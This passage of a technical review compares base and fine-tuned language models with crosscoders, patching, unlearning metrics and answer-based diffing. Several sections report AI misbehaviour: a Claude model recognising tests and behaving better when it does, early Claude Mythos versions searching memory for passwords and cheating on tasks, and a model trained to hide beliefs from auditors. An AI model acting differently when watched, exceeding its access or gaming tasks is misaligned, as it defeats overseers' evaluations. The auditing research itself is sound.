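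The small effect in the late layers is also hard to explain. After the final layer, only a rescaling and the matrix that scores possible next tokens remain, so if the patch covers every token position, copying the stream there should give the base model nearly the same score as the tuned one. If that copy made little difference, then the two models barely differ on these 80 pairs, and the jump at layer 8 comes from a hybrid of the two whose score overshoots both. This would also explain why copying in the other direction did so little. The study can't rule this out because it reports the size of each effect but not the share of the two models' difference that the effect reproduces.

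A second analysis used regression to predict the gain from how far the activations at each layer had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which the paper treats as confirmation. But the coefficient is −0.18, so larger movements at layer 8 went with smaller gains. The four directions keep about 15 per cent of the variance according to the paper's text, but 98.6 per cent according to its table. If the table is right, those directions contain nearly everything in the activations, so it is unsurprising that they reproduce the effect.

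The study used one pair of small models and 80 comparisons, so it justifies little more than a closer look at the middle layers. Zhou found that tuned late layers often depend on changes in earlier ones, which also makes it unlikely that a single layer could account for this kind of training.

### Safety latents after SimPO

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, with a version trained further with SimPO, a form of preference optimisation that, unlike DPO, needs no reference copy of the original model. People on a public site that ranks models by blind votes preferred the SimPO version, but adjusting the ranking for style removed part of its lead and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss.

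The direct comparison, the only one in the study that isolates the SimPO run, found no latents exclusive to either model. The crosscoder used BatchTopK and had 114,688 latents at layer 20, most with a relative decoder norm between 0.3 and 0.6. Minder and colleagues also found no exclusive latents for two other models that had received further training after their chat stage.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model separately with the pretrained Gemma-2-9b. They found 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. They used a language model to sort the latents into categories based on the passages that most activated each one, and they report how each category's share of the list changed. The counts in the last column are reconstructed from those shares, which fit totals of 112 and 89 latents.

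| Category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 and 19 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 and 8 |
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 and 4 |
| Model self-reference | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 and 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 and 1 |

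The 32.8 per cent rise in the share of safety latents comes from one extra latent on a shorter list. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially because each list comes from a separately trained crosscoder. A DPO version of the same chat model had a safety share about 9 per cent lower, with 16 safety latents compared with 18.

Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO strengthened safety mechanisms and may have weakened the model's checks on its own accuracy. They acknowledge that the comparison can't establish a causal link to performance. Each latent's label describes the text that activates it, so a "hallucination detection" latent may respond to discussions of false claims without preventing the model from making them. The differences they found are in the model's representations, and the direct comparison suggests that most of them did not come from SimPO.

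### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have started comparing snapshots of their own models before release and publishing the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports what Anthropic believed to be the first such examination of a frontier model's internals. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots. It then measured which features became more or less active between an early snapshot and the final model.

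Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations rose most on tests that tempt a model to misbehave. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose most on two of the four test sets. On one of these, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, so the rise can't be a by-product of the model writing that it was being tested. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents. Anthropic interprets these results to mean that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent.

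The researchers also compared outputs, with a method called logit diff amplification. It generates text from

amplified logits = final logits + α × (final logits − earlier logits)

so a positive α exaggerates whatever distinguishes the final model from the earlier one. The amplified model said more often that it was in a test, and often said so sooner. It also became blunter with users who had their facts wrong, perhaps because training had reduced sycophancy.

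A rise in a feature is a change in the model's representations, which may or may not affect its behaviour. To test this, Anthropic weakened 14 related directions, one at a time, in 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions. With no direction weakened, the final model never took the harmful action, and in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios its output stated that it was being tested. Weakening any of the directions made such statements less frequent, and weakening some of them raised the rate of harmful actions, to 8 or 9 per cent at most. Intervening on ten random features at the same strength produced no harmful actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11 per cent of cases without any intervention. In another set of scenarios, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whichever direction the researchers weakened.

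Anthropic infers that the rise in the "fake or suspicious content" feature is probably part of the reason the model misbehaved less on these tests as training continued. This is plausible, and it would make the feature a mediator of the change, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because steering subtracts a vector of fixed size at every token and may push a feature well below any level it had in the early snapshot. A closer test would return the feature to its early level on the same prompts and check whether the early behaviour came back. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the directions combine awareness of testing with ethical behaviour. In unmodified runs of the early snapshot, the features predicted only weakly which answers would be harmful.

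Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### When a feature's effect changes

A later attempt at the same kind of comparison was less successful. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines why early versions of the model sometimes took reckless actions, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords they had not been given. The researchers took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and post-trained models continue them.

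Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The transcripts came from the post-trained model's own failures, which may bias the comparison towards increases. Anthropic also notes that the transcript text before the cut may already have been subtly misaligned, which would make the pretrained model look worse than it is.

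On the same text, the model's directions for emotions were about as active after post-training as before, while its directions for careful, rigorous characters were more active. Strengthening these character directions made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often, so their increased activity is consistent with the modest fall in destructive actions. But the researchers could not generally trace the changes in behaviour to particular features. They found no clear relation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. Post-training had also changed the effects of many features.

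If a feature is as active after training as before but now leads to a different action, later components probably respond to it differently. The changed mechanisms are then among those components, and neither a list of features whose activation rose or fell nor a crosscoder at one layer would find them.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict from a feature's label. In the password transcript, the researchers steered with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Both weakening and strengthening it reduced the searching, but for different reasons. With the feature weakened, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, whereas with it strengthened, the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In other transcripts, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more likely and a larger one led to refusals. A developer who knew only that this feature had risen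 during training could not tell whether the model had become safer.

Anthropic found an explanation for some of the behaviours without looking inside the model. It searched the training data for key phrases and commands from the transcripts and found examples in which very similar actions had been rewarded. The company suspects that at least some of the changes are easier to explain by these examples than by any general internal mechanism.

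## What unlearning changed

Unlearning has a narrower aim than preference training, because the developer can name the knowledge to remove. Suppose a model used to say which school Harry Potter attends and now says it doesn't know. Training may have erased the fact from the weights that stored it. It may instead have left those weights alone and changed how the model retrieves the fact or turns it into an answer.

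Training may have erased a fact or only suppressed it, and these two hypotheses predict different intervention targets. If training erased the fact, the targets are the components that store it. If training only suppressed it, those components changed little or not at all, and the targets are elsewhere, for example in late layers that now lower the answer's score. A run can also do both. The model's answers look the same either way. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that changes near the output can hide a concept completely, while how much of it survives in the hidden states depends only on the rest of the network.

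### Putting parts of the base model back

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish the hypotheses by restoring parts of the base model in the tuned one. They applied unlearning to ten well-known concepts in LLaMA2-7B-chat, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars, and to ten in OLMo-7B, using DPO and gradient difference. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted text while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's.

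As in the toxicity studies, they treated an MLP block's output as a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient (the neuron's activation). They restored one ingredient at a time, in five consecutive layers, and computed

score = 1 − (distance from base logits after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

where the distance is the mean squared difference over the next 30 tokens.

| What they restored | Score |
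|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001, whichever layers they chose |
| Attention outputs, from the middle layers onwards | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention outputs also changes the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues blocked this effect, restoring attention alone reached only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the late coefficients still reached 0.8.

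The first row alone would be weak evidence. If training had damaged the value vectors and also lowered their coefficients, restoring the vectors would do little while the coefficients stayed low. The third row mostly rules out such damage in the late layers, because the tuned model's own value vectors produced nearly the base model's logits once they had their old coefficients.

But the coefficients are activations, so restoring them also undoes any changes passed on from earlier layers. The late neurons are therefore mediators, and the mechanisms that unlearning changed could be in any earlier layer. Copying back the neurons' incoming weights would have tested for a change in the late layers themselves. The score also compares all the logits, so it could rise without the correct answer becoming the model's top prediction.

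### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, instead measure how much of the knowledge another model can still use from the tuned model's activations. Their Unlearning Depth Score needs three models: the base model, the tuned model after unlearning, and a reference model trained without the target data. The procedure for one question is:

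1. Give the base model the question and its correct answer, and record the average log-probability per token of the key phrase in the answer.
2. Run the reference model on the same text. Copy its residual stream after one layer into the base model, at the positions that predict the key phrase, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this fall Δ₁.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
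4. Do the same with the tuned model's residual stream, and call the fall Δ₂.
5. For each layer kept, compute the ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
6. Average the ratios, weighting each layer by its Δ₁.

If the tuned model's activations still contain the fact, the base model's later layers can use it, so Δ₂ is close to zero. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the tuned model's activations are as unhelpful as the reference model's.

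The table shows every second layer for one question, whose key phrase was "historical fiction". The tuned model's developers had used DPO to make it prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The products of each ratio and its Δ₁ sum to 0.862, and the Δ₁ column sums to 4.249, so the score for these layers is 0.862/4.249, or about 0.20. Including the layers in between gives 0.209. The logit lens gave 0.801 on the same question, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. Lee, Kim and Jo's explanation is that unlearning shifted the activations into a form that the base model's remaining layers could decode but the fixed output matrix could not.

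Layer 15 is the last layer, so the patch there shows almost exactly what the tuned model predicts. A fall of 0.436 lowers the probability per token by about 35 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the reference model. The tuned model therefore retained the answer even at its output. It had learned to start with "I don't know", and the test bypassed this by supplying the beginning of the correct answer.

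### How well the score works

Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 metrics on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured a metric's faithfulness by how well it separates 30 models trained on the target data from 30 trained without it, and reported this as an AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random model from one group scores higher than a random model from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested robustness on 150 tuned models from eight unlearning methods, excluding models that had lost too much general ability or that the metric did not classify as unlearned. A robust metric changes little when a model's weights are compressed to 4 bits, and brief retraining on the target data changes it as it would for the reference model.

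| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Truth ratio (probability of correct versus incorrect answers) | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| Fisher information (sensitivity of the loss to each weight) | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.648 | 0.026 |

Centred kernel alignment measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats a persistently low value as a sign of irreversible forgetting. The measure performed poorly here, which suggests caution about that interpretation, since training can rearrange activations without removing knowledge. The two uses differ somewhat, though, because Lee, Kim and Jo scored similarity to the reference model.

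The Unlearning Depth Score also tracked partial knowledge. For models trained without 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the target data, it was 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. But the faithfulness test included no model that had learned the facts and then had them suppressed. The test shows that the score detects knowledge, which is easier than distinguishing suppression from deletion.

The score also can't show where a fact is stored. The patch covers only the positions that predict the answer, so the base model's later attention heads can still copy the fact from earlier words, such as the author's name. An early layer that stores the fact may therefore have a small Δ₁ because the fact has not yet reached those positions. The score shows how early the tuned model's activations at those positions lack the fact, but the lack may be caused by changes elsewhere.

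Depth also varies within a single run. In one model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 on average, while questions with other answers, such as names and titles, scored below 0.05. A developer looking only at the overall average of 0.076 would miss this difference.

### What the reference model supplies

A model that never saw the target data may still guess some of the answers, and the reference model shows how often. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found that TOFU's reference model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the target answers, compared with about 8 on similar questions that no model had been taught. Answers about TOFU's invented authors are apparently predictable from the style of the remaining data. When the paper's test required unlearned models to behave on the target questions as models do on untaught ones,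 it rejected all 16 candidates in every seed.

They also prove that, under assumptions about how the candidates can be ranked, an auditor without the reference model can always choose an adequately unlearned model if and only if the observable data determine the reference model's loss on the target facts. This condition fails when the remaining data might or might not imply the forgotten fact. The same observations then fit two different standards for adequate unlearning, so the standard is not identifiable.

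Auditors rarely have a reference model because building one means repeating the training without the target data, which *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) calls impractical for large deployments. If dangerous knowledge is scattered through a pretraining corpus, the developer may not know which documents to leave out. Rebuilding the reference also gives different results. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt theirs several times, a tenth of the facts typically moved by more than 0.93 nats, and in the noisiest model family by more than 2.92 nats.

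Without a reference, an auditor can still run the second patching stage and average Δ₂. On the 150 models, that average gave almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). The auditor can use it to tell which of two methods unlearned more deeply, but not whether either unlearned deeply enough.

### Hidden features in a small network

It is easier to tell hiding from deletion in a network where researchers know the features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a small autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them:

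h = E·x

x̂ = ReLU(U·h + b)

Features A and B were given opposite directions in h, so removing B's direction would also remove A's. The network was then trained to keep its output for B near zero. In the first experiment, the encoder E was frozen, so training could change only the weights and biases of the output layer.

After this training, B's output detected B with an AUROC of 0.505, no better than guessing. Restoring B's old bias, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.815. The feature still increased its own score, but the new bias kept that score below zero, so ReLU set it to zero. Recovery was incomplete, as the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B, with about 1 per cent false positives.

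The researchers also checked that they had recovered B and had not just increased its output. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value increased B's output too, but mostly on inputs without B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159.

In a second set of 30 networks, Samanta and colleagues compared suppression with a frozen encoder to suppression with a trainable one.

| Test for B after suppression | Frozen encoder | Trainable encoder |
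|---|---|---|
| Output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe on h | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision-tree probe on h | 0.931 | 0.722 |

A probe is a separate classifier trained to read a property from activations. With the trainable encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped and a linear probe could barely detect B, but a more flexible tree probe still could. Adding a little noise to h reduced the tree probe's accuracy to chance, so training had weakened the feature without deleting it. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

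This weakening can occur without any loss on B's own output. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, the length of B's encoder direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they also removed B from the inputs, the length stayed at 0.2. B was interfering with the other reconstructions, so shrinking its encoder direction improved them. In unlearning, the part of the loss meant to preserve other abilities could likewise weaken mechanisms that interfere with those abilities. Samanta and colleagues caution that their network doesn't establish this for language models.

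### Unlearning runs with known targets

Some unlearning methods train only chosen parts of a language model and freeze the rest, so researchers know which parts could have changed. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones would reveal the trained parts, but these models are useful for testing other diagnostics that a developer might need after full fine-tuning.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) trained GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the birth cities of invented people, then made them unlearn 48 of these facts with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the correct answers as rejected ones. In some runs, Kaleem trained only the upper layers, so the facts had to remain in the frozen layers below. For comparison, Kaleem trained other models without ever including the 48 facts.

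Linear probes could separate the partly frozen models from the never-taught ones (AUROC 0.81 to 0.91), but answers alone could not (0.51 to 0.58). The logit lens also showed where the trained region began, because its readings matched the base model's exactly up to the last frozen layer and diverged only above it. Freezing guarantees this match, so any layer-by-layer comparison should find the same boundary. The logit lens did not show which components within the trained region changed.

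The size of the activation change was a poor guide to what unlearning had changed. Kaleem tested a rule under which a change counts as specific to the target facts if their activations moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for other people. A method that provably removes all linear information about the cities failed this test on GPT-2, while the final layer of a Qwen3 model whose other 27 layers were frozen passed it.

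Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a harder case because the trained parts are in the middle of the network. It pushes activations on the target prompts towards a random direction. In Qwen3, Kaleem applied this push at block 21 and trained only the MLPs of blocks 18 to 20. The results, as AUROC against a never-taught model, were:

| Diagnostic | RMU on Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe at block 21 | 0.54 |
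| Logit lens, strongest reading in the middle layers | 0.76 |
| Gain on held-out facts after retraining on the others | 0.82 |

The probe suggests that the cities are gone, and the other two suggest that something remains. Kaleem thinks fast relearning may depend on weights that are still close to their old values. None of the three identifies blocks 18 to 20 as the ones that changed. Lee, Kim and Jo also had 18 RMU models with known trained layers. They could have checked whether their layer ratios stay at zero until the first trained layer, but they did not report this test.

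Every unlearned model gave the correct city a much lower probability than a never-taught model did, by about 8 nats after RMU and nearly 60 in the partly frozen Qwen3 models. This comparison flagged them all, because never having learned the fact would not explain such a low probability. The 2.82-nat gap that Yang and Yeung found is in the opposite direction, although Kaleem equates the two. Yang and Yeung's models had a lower loss on paraphrased target facts than a never-taught model, which means that they had retained those facts.

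### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a testbed for interpretability methods, which usually have no correct answer to check against. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Using probes, they found that the sport becomes readable in the early layers, from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B. They concluded that the MLP blocks in those layers look up the fact and that later components extract it to form the answer.

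They then trained only the lookup blocks, or only the components that tracing methods ranked highest for their effect on the output. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, mostly selected late components. For edits to general facts, it selected 60 per cent of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected more evenly, taking 30 per cent of the extraction weights and 36 per cent of the lookup weights.

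When used to unlearn all basketball players, the lookup edit and the attribution-patching edit both reduced direct answers to almost zero. On multiple-choice questions, however, the model edited at the lookup blocks gave the old answer 11 per cent of the time, while the model edited at the components traced by attribution patching gave it 77 per cent of the time. The figure for training the whole model was 20 per cent, so much of the difference between the two edits comes from the traced components being a poor place to edit.

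In a related experiment, models were edited to associate selected athletes with new sports. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at the traced components, and were least able to recover it from models edited at the lookup blocks. The probes gave a rough indication of whether the edit had reached the early layers, but this evidence is partly circular because similar probes were used to choose the lookup layers.

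To separate causal involvement in an answer from editable storage, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) supplements tracing with weight transplantation, a form of weight patching.

Guo and colleagues also examined which parts of the model an unrestricted edit would alter, by learning which weights to set to zero. The edit removed 1.3 per cent of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.12 per cent in the extraction MLPs and 0.10 per cent in the lookup MLPs. The researchers take this as evidence that ordinary unlearning mainly targets extraction. The figures support that for the attention heads, but the edit removed almost the same share of weights from each group of MLPs.

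## One planted change read by every method

In a real safety fine-tuning run, nobody knows exactly which mechanisms training changed, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which one is wrong. A network small enough to work out by hand avoids this problem. The one below has an input x, three components and an output y.

| | Base model | Tuned model | Base value at x = 1 | Tuned value at x = 1 |
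|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | x | 2x | 1 | 2 |
| v | u | u | 1 | 2 |
| d | u | 3u | 1 | 6 |
| y | v + 0.05d | v + 0.05d | 1.05 | 2.30 |

Training changed the rules for u and d, so these are the two intervention targets. Component v only passes u along, and d has little effect on the output. The output rises by 1.25, and the patching rows in the next table show shares of that rise.

| Measurement at x = 1 | u | v | d |
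|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation change | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Own change on the base model's input | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Own change on the tuned model's input | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Recovery from copying the tuned activation into the base model | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Recovery from copying the tuned weights into the base model | 0.84 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Share lost when copying the base weights into the tuned model | 0.92 | 0 | 0.16 |

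Activation size ranks d first by a wide margin, although d contributes least to the new output. It also gives u and v the same value. This measure was similarly misleading for the distractor heads in Asiaee's transformer, but d, unlike those heads, is a target.

Own change identifies exactly the right components, but it is a poor measure of their importance, because d has the largest own change but the smaller effect on y. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Hu and colleagues that extends this idea from single prompts to whole functions. The method trains a correction for each of the base model's MLP blocks so that the corrected block behaves like the tuned one. In this network, the ideal corrections would be x for u, nothing for v and 2u for d.

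### Two sets that both recover everything

When a developer copies u's activation into the base model, v and d recompute from it and the output reaches 2.10. Copying v's activation alone gives 2.05, so v looks almost as important as u. The three separate recoveries add up to 1.84 because u and v carry the same effect.

Copying u and d together recovers the whole rise, and so does copying v and d. A search for the smallest set with full recovery would find both pairs but wouldn't show which one is correct. Patching in the opposite direction doesn't distinguish them either, because putting the base values of v and d into the tuned model also removes the whole rise.

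Copying the tuned weights into the base model correctly gives v a score of zero. But d scores only 0.08, because its new rule receives an input of 1 in the base model instead of 2. A developer who ignored scores below 0.10 would miss a real target. The scores for u and d add up to 0.92, and the missing 0.08 is the interaction between them. Copying the base weights into the tuned model counts that interaction in both losses, so they add up to 1.08.

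*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide such interactions among the mechanisms. This value is the average of each mechanism's contribution over every order of replacement. If u changes first, it contributes 0.84 and d contributes 0.16. If d changes first, it contributes 0.08 and u contributes 0.92. The averages are 0.88 for u and 0.12 for d, and v gets zero in every order. The calculation needs up to 2ⁿ combinations for n mechanisms, so a large network requires approximations.

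Their paper also has a simpler method for the joint distribution of all the variables. It splits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions exactly into one term per mechanism, so the order in which mechanisms are replaced doesn't matter. The method can't work here because, without noise, even a small change to a rule makes the KL divergence infinite.

### One latent for three components

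Every activation in both models is a multiple of x, so for positive inputs a crosscoder trained on all three components together needs only one latent. Its direction is (1, 1, 1) in the base model, with length 1.73, and (2, 2, 6) in the tuned model, with length 6.63. The relative decoder norm is

½ [1 + (6.63 − 1.73) / 6.63] ≈ 0.87

This value is too high for a shared latent but just below the 0.9 cut-off that Minder and colleagues use for a tuned-only latent. The latent correctly represents the change as growth in one existing quantity, but it can't separate u, v and d because all three rise and fall together.

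Training a separate crosscoder on each component would give worse results. The relative norm would be 0.75 for both u and v, so the target and the relay would look identical. For d it would be 0.92, so the usual cut-off would label the latent as exclusive to the tuned model, even though the base model has the same quantity at a sixth of the strength. A difference SAE would learn the direction (1, 1, 5), which gives the same ranking as activation size.

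Barez and colleagues recommend treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis, even when it comes from a BatchTopK crosscoder, because it may be an old feature that training rotated.

### Regression with and without the wiring

A researcher who knows the wiring can identify both targets from activations alone by regressing each component on its true parent. The slope for u on x goes from 1 to 2 and the slope for d on u goes from 1 to 3, while the slope for v on u stays at 1.

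Without knowing the wiring, the researcher might regress v on d. That slope falls from 1 to 1/3, so v wrongly appears to have changed. Squires and colleagues' criterion correctly identifies d as changed and v as unchanged, but it misses u because u equals v in both models.

Preferring the graph with the fewest changes doesn't identify the right graph either. Suppose the arrows ran from x to v, from v to u and from u to d. The same data would then also require two changes, to v and d. This is the wrong pair that activation patching could not rule out.

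### Needs, assumptions and typical mistakes

The table below extends the comparison to real networks, where the developer also has to choose prompts, components and layers.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it identifies | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation change | Activations from both models on the same prompts | Larger shifts matter more | Where the models differ | A component that relays an upstream change |
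| Own change | Both sets of weights | The chosen components are the right units | Functions that changed on the tested inputs | A rescaled neuron inside a block that computes the same function |
| Regression on known parents | Activations and the wiring | Inputs overlap, or the regression has the right form | Changed mechanisms | An unchanged component whose inputs moved outside the old range |
| Tests for unknown targets | Two datasets of noisy variables | Faithfulness, and usually no hidden common causes | Targets and a class of possible graphs | A variable that shares an unmeasured cause with a real target |
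| Activation patching | The base model and the tuned model's activations | The hybrid network behaves sensibly | Sets of components that can carry the behaviour | A relay such as v |
| Weight patching | Both sets of weights | Each change has some effect alone | Changed weights that affect the chosen score | A head whose query and key weights were rescaled, if only the queries are copied |
| Crosscoder | Activations on a large body of text | Features are directions, active on the same tokens in both models | Directions that differ at the chosen layer | A shared feature that is weaker in the base model |
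| Difference SAE or *Delta-Crosscoder* | Activations on a large body of text | A few directions explain the difference | Directions along which activations moved | An old feature that became stronger, taken for a new one |
| Comparing answers | Answers from both models | The prompts bring out the change | Differences in behaviour | A side effect of training, taken for its main result |

In the toy network, own change and weight patching complement each other. Own change rules out v and detects the change in d, while weight patching shows that u matters much more than d.

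### Describing the answers in plain language

Someone who saw only the outputs of the toy network would learn that y had gone from 1.05x to 2.30x. That says nothing about u, v or d, but for some purposes it may be all that an auditor needs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, from February 2026, tests how much one can learn from answers alone. It collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and turned them into hypotheses in two ways:

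- A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A clustering program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis.
- A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processed all the answers. An SAE trained on the reader showed which features were active more often on one model's answers, and a language model put these features into words.

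The SAE in this comparison analyses the reader model's activations, not the internals of the two models under study. The results therefore compare two ways of reading text and can't show whether crosscoders or patching are worth the effort.

A language-model judge checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the judge found the behaviour at all, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it picked the model that the hypothesis named. Earlier work had combined the two into something like

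frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This gives a score of 0.1 both to a behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of pairs and always identifies the right model, and to one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55 per cent of the time. The first is probably far more interesting for a safety audit.

One test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made it broadly misaligned. These are some of the hypotheses about the tuned model:

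| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| It gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Its answers are much shorter | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| It makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |

Both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language model noticed that the answers had shrunk, from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

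Across the study's three pairs of models, the two methods' findings were similar in frequency and in interestingness, which other language models rated from 1 to 5. Interestingness averaged only 1.8 to 2.7, so most findings were fairly dull. Accuracy averaged above 87 per cent for both methods on the two deliberately fine-tuned models. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite it was lower, at 63 per cent for the language-model method and 72 per cent for the SAE method.

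The hypotheses differed most clearly in how abstract they were. The language model's averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 out of 5 for abstraction, and the SAE's between 2.4 and 3.5. For example, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer Gemini version used more tables, while the SAE's was that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that tables are made of. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent of answers.

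Neither method found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma-2-9b trained to assume that its user is a woman. They instead found shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training. A follow-up showed that they missed the behaviour because it rarely appeared. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and even on those, both the original and the tuned model made it less than 7 per cent of the time.

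### Looking below the answers

Logits contain more information than answers, because a token can become much more likely without ever being the model's choice. *Diff Mining* therefore looks for changes in logits on unrelated text. With its recommended settings, it runs both models on 1,000 pieces of web text and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then reports the tokens that appear most often in these lists.

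The method found more relevant tokens than the averaged activation differences of Minder and colleagues, and an auditing agent that received the tokens also did better. This held for every mixture of training data, including a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text that had weakened the activation method. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, a variant that sorts the tokens into groups separated the two subjects. Another group was almost entirely all-caps fragments from the headings of the training documents.

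*Diff Mining* also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly, and then trained to hide them. In earlier auditing exercises with these beliefs, some teams had failed after tens of researcher-hours. One pass of the method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it found "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

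This would give an auditor a good start, but matching a token to a belief is easier when you already have the list of beliefs. With 52 beliefs on subjects from chemistry to population figures, some common words would match by chance. An auditor also can't tell from the word "chocolate" what the model believes about it.

A natural language autoencoder learns, without labelled examples, to describe an activation in words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether it can also describe the difference between two models' activations. The paper's condition for trusting such a description is that the mapping from activations to words is compositional, meaning roughly that the description of a combination follows from the descriptions of its parts. Even a perfect description would cover v's inherited change as readily as u's own change.

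Most of this evidence, like the backdoor evidence, comes from models with planted behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well interpretability methods work on such models depends strongly on how researchers trained those models, so a method's high score may partly reflect the training recipe.

### Standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues approach usefulness from the auditor's side. They propose ten standards for explaining a shift in behaviour, in four groups:

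- Comparability: measure both models in the same way, locate the change in a named part of the network, and connect it to the change in behaviour.
- Validity: check that the explanation survives reworded prompts and new training seeds, and that it is specific to this training run.
- Actionability: test the explanation by intervening, and find something that a developer can adjust.
- Monitoring: find when the change appeared during training, link every claim to its data and settings, and separate correlations from evidence based on interventions.

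To check that a change is specific to the run, they use a placebo model, a copy fine-tuned in the same way on different data. In their main example, they trained a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, and the share of urgent cases in which it recommended urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. A placebo model trained on correct advice showed no significant change, so fine-tuning on medical text in general doesn't explain the fall.

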